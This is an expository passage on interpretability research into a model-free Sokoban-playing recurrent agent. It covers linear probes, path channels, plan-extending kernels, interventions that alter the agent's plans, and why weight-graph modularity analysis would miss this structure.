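Nobody seems to have tested whether lesions interact less as modules become more isolated. *MinShap* (2026), a method for handling redundant parts, assumes approximate independence under ablation and notes that redundancy or nonlinear interaction could violate this assumption. In one set of Ramavarapu and colleagues' agents, whose training encouraged separation between modules, cutting the output of both latent groups did far less harm than cutting the output of either one alone. This is a paradoxical lesion effect between whole modules.

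The closest direct test is in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, which divided a clothing-image classifier into 10 modules. The researchers split each module by layer and disabled the important pieces singly and in pairs. With one piece disabled, they counted a second as still important if disabling it too lowered accuracy by at least one more percentage point, and by more than disabling random groups of the same size did. If the second piece no longer mattered, they inferred that information flowed between the two. Pieces of the same module seemed to pass information to each other, as the module's wiring would suggest.

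That was an exploratory analysis of a single image classifier, and its modules were probably far from isolated. In networks trained the same way, about 65% of the connection weight of an average module led out of it. The grid agents would make a better test, because the strength of the penalty controls how isolated their modules are. A researcher could train agents at several penalty strengths, disable the modules separately and together, and see whether the joint effect on the action scores approaches the sum of the separate effects as the modules become more isolated.

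## A Sokoban agent whose planning was found without graph analysis

The Space Invaders player was hard to explain even with 19 neurons. Yet one of the most detailed explanations of any trained agent is of a network with 1.29 million parameters that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and nobody trained it to be sparse or modular. Researchers found that the network plans dozens of moves ahead, changed its plans by editing its activity, and worked out much of how it forms those plans. They began by guessing what the network might represent, not by looking for groups in its wiring.

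### A network that repeats its computation

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

The agent is model-free, which means that its designers gave it no model of how the game responds to its moves and no procedure for trying out moves in advance. Guez and colleagues introduced its design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, in 2019 and found that it solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before moving. Planning could explain this, but so could learned rules of thumb. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates which explanation is correct.

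The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network updates a channel by sliding small blocks of weights, called kernels, across the board. The kernels in these layers are 3 × 3, so a square's new value depends on that square and its eight neighbours. All three layers run three times before each move, and the channels carry over to the next move.

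This repetition matters because a 3 × 3 kernel moves information only one square at a time, so connecting a box to a distant target takes several passes. The network also sends a pooled summary of each channel to the whole board at once, but pooling discards positions.

Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which the agent must not block the entrance to a corridor, because it needs to reach a box at the far end. They also let the agent take extra "thinking steps", during which it saw the board but could not move. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridors were two squares long and three when they were 14 squares long. This is what we would expect if a plan has to grow along the corridor.

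*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a pause of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the agent more time to plan.

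### Reading future moves with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activity. For each possible answer $k$, it computes a score

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activities and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The highest score wins. Because a probe can only add up weighted activities, its success suggests that the network has already done most of the work.

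Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores two facts about each square: which way it will next push a box off the square, and which way it will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". They trained probes on records of the agent's games, in which the later moves were known. Each probe received the 32 activities at the square in question and nothing else, so it had only 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

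They scored the probes with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Averaged over the five answers, probes on the second layer scored 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent. Probes given only what was on the square scored 0.25 and 0.23.

That baseline is easy to beat, because it is hard to predict a square's future from its contents alone. In a more informative comparison, the probes also received the eight surrounding squares. The baseline for boxes doubled to 0.52, while the score from the network's activity rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The network had already gathered information from the surrounding squares and stored it at the relevant square.

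Bush and colleagues also tried probes for the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes received a whole layer's activity and had 64 times as many weights, but they beat their baseline only modestly. The agent apparently organises its plan by place rather than as an ordered list of moves, so a researcher who had tried only these probes might have concluded that there was no plan.

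Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on a network of the same design and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded pushes as arrows on the board, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. The agent formed a new route when the researchers added a wall across the planned one, but it sometimes kept the longer route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

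As with the correlations in Gross and Spieker's graphs, only an intervention could show whether the agent uses this information.

### Changing the agent's plan

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activity at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar overall size.

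| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better than the random probes used as controls. But the random probes' success rates on the agent's route had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it.

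In another experiment, the intervention made the agent play better, which is harder to dismiss as disruption. In 200 further levels, the agent always failed without thinking time because it pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed. Adding the weights for a suitable step or push let it solve levels it otherwise failed. But changing only the box's plan in layer 2 was no better than adding random weights.

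Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on 24,000 situations from difficult levels, trying to change one move at a time. Their box probe produced the chosen move in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a case counted as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked. The probe for the agent's own direction reached only 7.1% and 20.7%.

Differences in both the tests and the networks probably explain why these results fall below the 90% or more in the hand-built levels. The hand-built levels always offered a second route to a solution, while an arbitrary move in a hard level may make it unsolvable. The box probe seemed to fail mainly when the new move would have led to an obvious dead end. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. An agent that replans is hard to steer with a single edit, so a low success rate is weak evidence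 that the edited activity is unimportant.

### Plans stored in channels

Probes mix all the channels in a layer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers found that single channels often hold part of the plan. A "push right" channel, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

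| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Routes in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three rows make up 59 "path channels". To test whether these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory at each step by setting their stored values to zero, then let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

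They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes, and 53.2% of the time with the agent channels, compared with 20.7%. Only the improvement for the agent channels exceeds the margin of error. The researchers' explanation is that probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

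Short-term channels store pushes planned for about the next ten steps, and long-term channels store later ones. This lets the agent plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

### Kernels that extend, prune and choose

Once they knew what the channels meant, the researchers could read the kernels between them. Along one row of the board, a kernel acts on a channel $h$ like this:

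$$h'(x) = a\,h(x-1) + b\,h(x) + c\,h(x+1)$$

In a "push right" channel, a large $a$ copies activity one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. A large $c$ copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target.

Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 7. Kernels that read the board start by activating square 1, where the box is, and square 6, from which a push to the right would reach the target. If existing activity stays in place, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active after one pass of both kernels. A second pass activates squares 3 and 4, and the two halves meet.

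Other kernels carry activity from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a turn to the route. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same kernels carry these values back along a failed route and erase it, so an alternative can replace it. In one large level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the agent planned a route through it. They repeated the test across 512 levels at moments when a route was fading next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

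When two routes start from the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at that square, and the stronger one wins. After the researchers cut the kernels between "push down" and "push right", both routes stayed active.

This mechanism favours the route that connects first, which is usually the shortest. To separate connection order from length, the researchers planted a 13-square route and a 7-square route in the network's memory, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when they left the longer route three squares short. A natural description of its behaviour, that it looks for the shortest route, would have predicted the wrong choice in the first test.

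The researchers also used this account to improve the agent. To run the network on boards larger than those used in training, they replaced its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a probe. On these larger boards, activity faded before a long route was complete, and the network failed on every zigzag level larger than 15 × 15. After they multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the channels by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Much stronger kernels made the activity chaotic.

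Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and extension kernels. Most also showed the pattern of mutual suppression.

### What remains unexplained

The account leaves 21 channels unlabelled and does not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The clean kernels in the explanation are averages over many kernels, most of which depart from the ideal pattern, often because they are shifted or include an extra square.

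Whether the process counts as search depends partly on how search is defined. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues could find no representation of each plan's value, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They later described routes that compete by strength of activity, which works somewhat like a value but does not track reward closely.

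Bush and colleagues also found similar signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports implicit planning in recurrent agents that forage for food. But the detailed account of channels and kernels covers only one design in one game, and that design was easier to study because its channels have the same layout as the board. In an ordinary fully connected policy network, researchers would not know where to look for the plan for a particular square.

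### What a weight graph would have shown

None of these papers reports running community detection on the Sokoban agent, so the comparison with graph methods rests on argument rather than experiment.

A graph analysis could make each channel a node, as Filan and colleagues did with convolutional networks, and reduce each kernel to a single strength. A kernel with $a = 1$ and $c = 0$ extends routes forward, and one with $a = 0$ and $c = 1$ extends them backward, but both would become edges of strength 1. Strengths without signs also wouldn't show that "push down" suppresses "push right", so an algorithm might put these competing channels in the same group.

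The alternative is to give every square of every channel its own node. The network uses the same kernel everywhere, so on a 10 × 10 board the nine weights of one kernel become 784 connections. If all nine weights are equal and the graph contains only this channel, dividing the board into quarters leaves 676 of the 784 connections inside a quarter and gives a modularity Q of 0.86 − 0.25 = 0.61. That is twice the level Newman takes as a sign of a good division, even though every quarter does the same job. The score is high only because kernels connect nearby squares. In the real network, connections between channels and the pooled summary would change the figure, but kernel reuse would still be a problem.

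The agent also forms its plan over time. Its weights are the same before it has a route, while it is discarding a bad one and after it has settled on a good one, so a fixed division of the weight graph can't distinguish these stages. The effect of a single connection can change too. The long-term "push down" channel is always connected to its short-term counterpart, but at a given square the signal gets through only after an earlier push to the right is over. A static division suited Soligo and colleagues' grid agents much better because their modules had stable functions.

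The weights were still essential to the explanation. From them, the researchers learned how routes grow, which channels compete, and what to strengthen for larger boards. Using the weights alone, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the competition between directions appeared within the first 1% of training. The channels have fairly distinct roles, although nothing in training penalised connections or rewarded clusters. The structure was informative, but to know which kernels to compare, the researchers first had to learn what each channel represented and correct for channels whose activity sits a square or two away from the place it describes.

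A graph that kept the sign and direction of each kernel might recover some of this without labels. Researchers could test this by grouping the 96 channels from their weights alone and measuring how well the groups match those found by hand. If they matched well, graph analysis could at least suggest which channels to inspect together.

A later experiment with AI research systems also suggests that much of the work is choosing the right variables. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the original findings, though they missed that plans grow from both ends. Other AI research systems, built on some of the same language models, recovered between 6% and 19%. Du and Chung attribute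 those poor results partly to unsuitable early choices of what to probe for.
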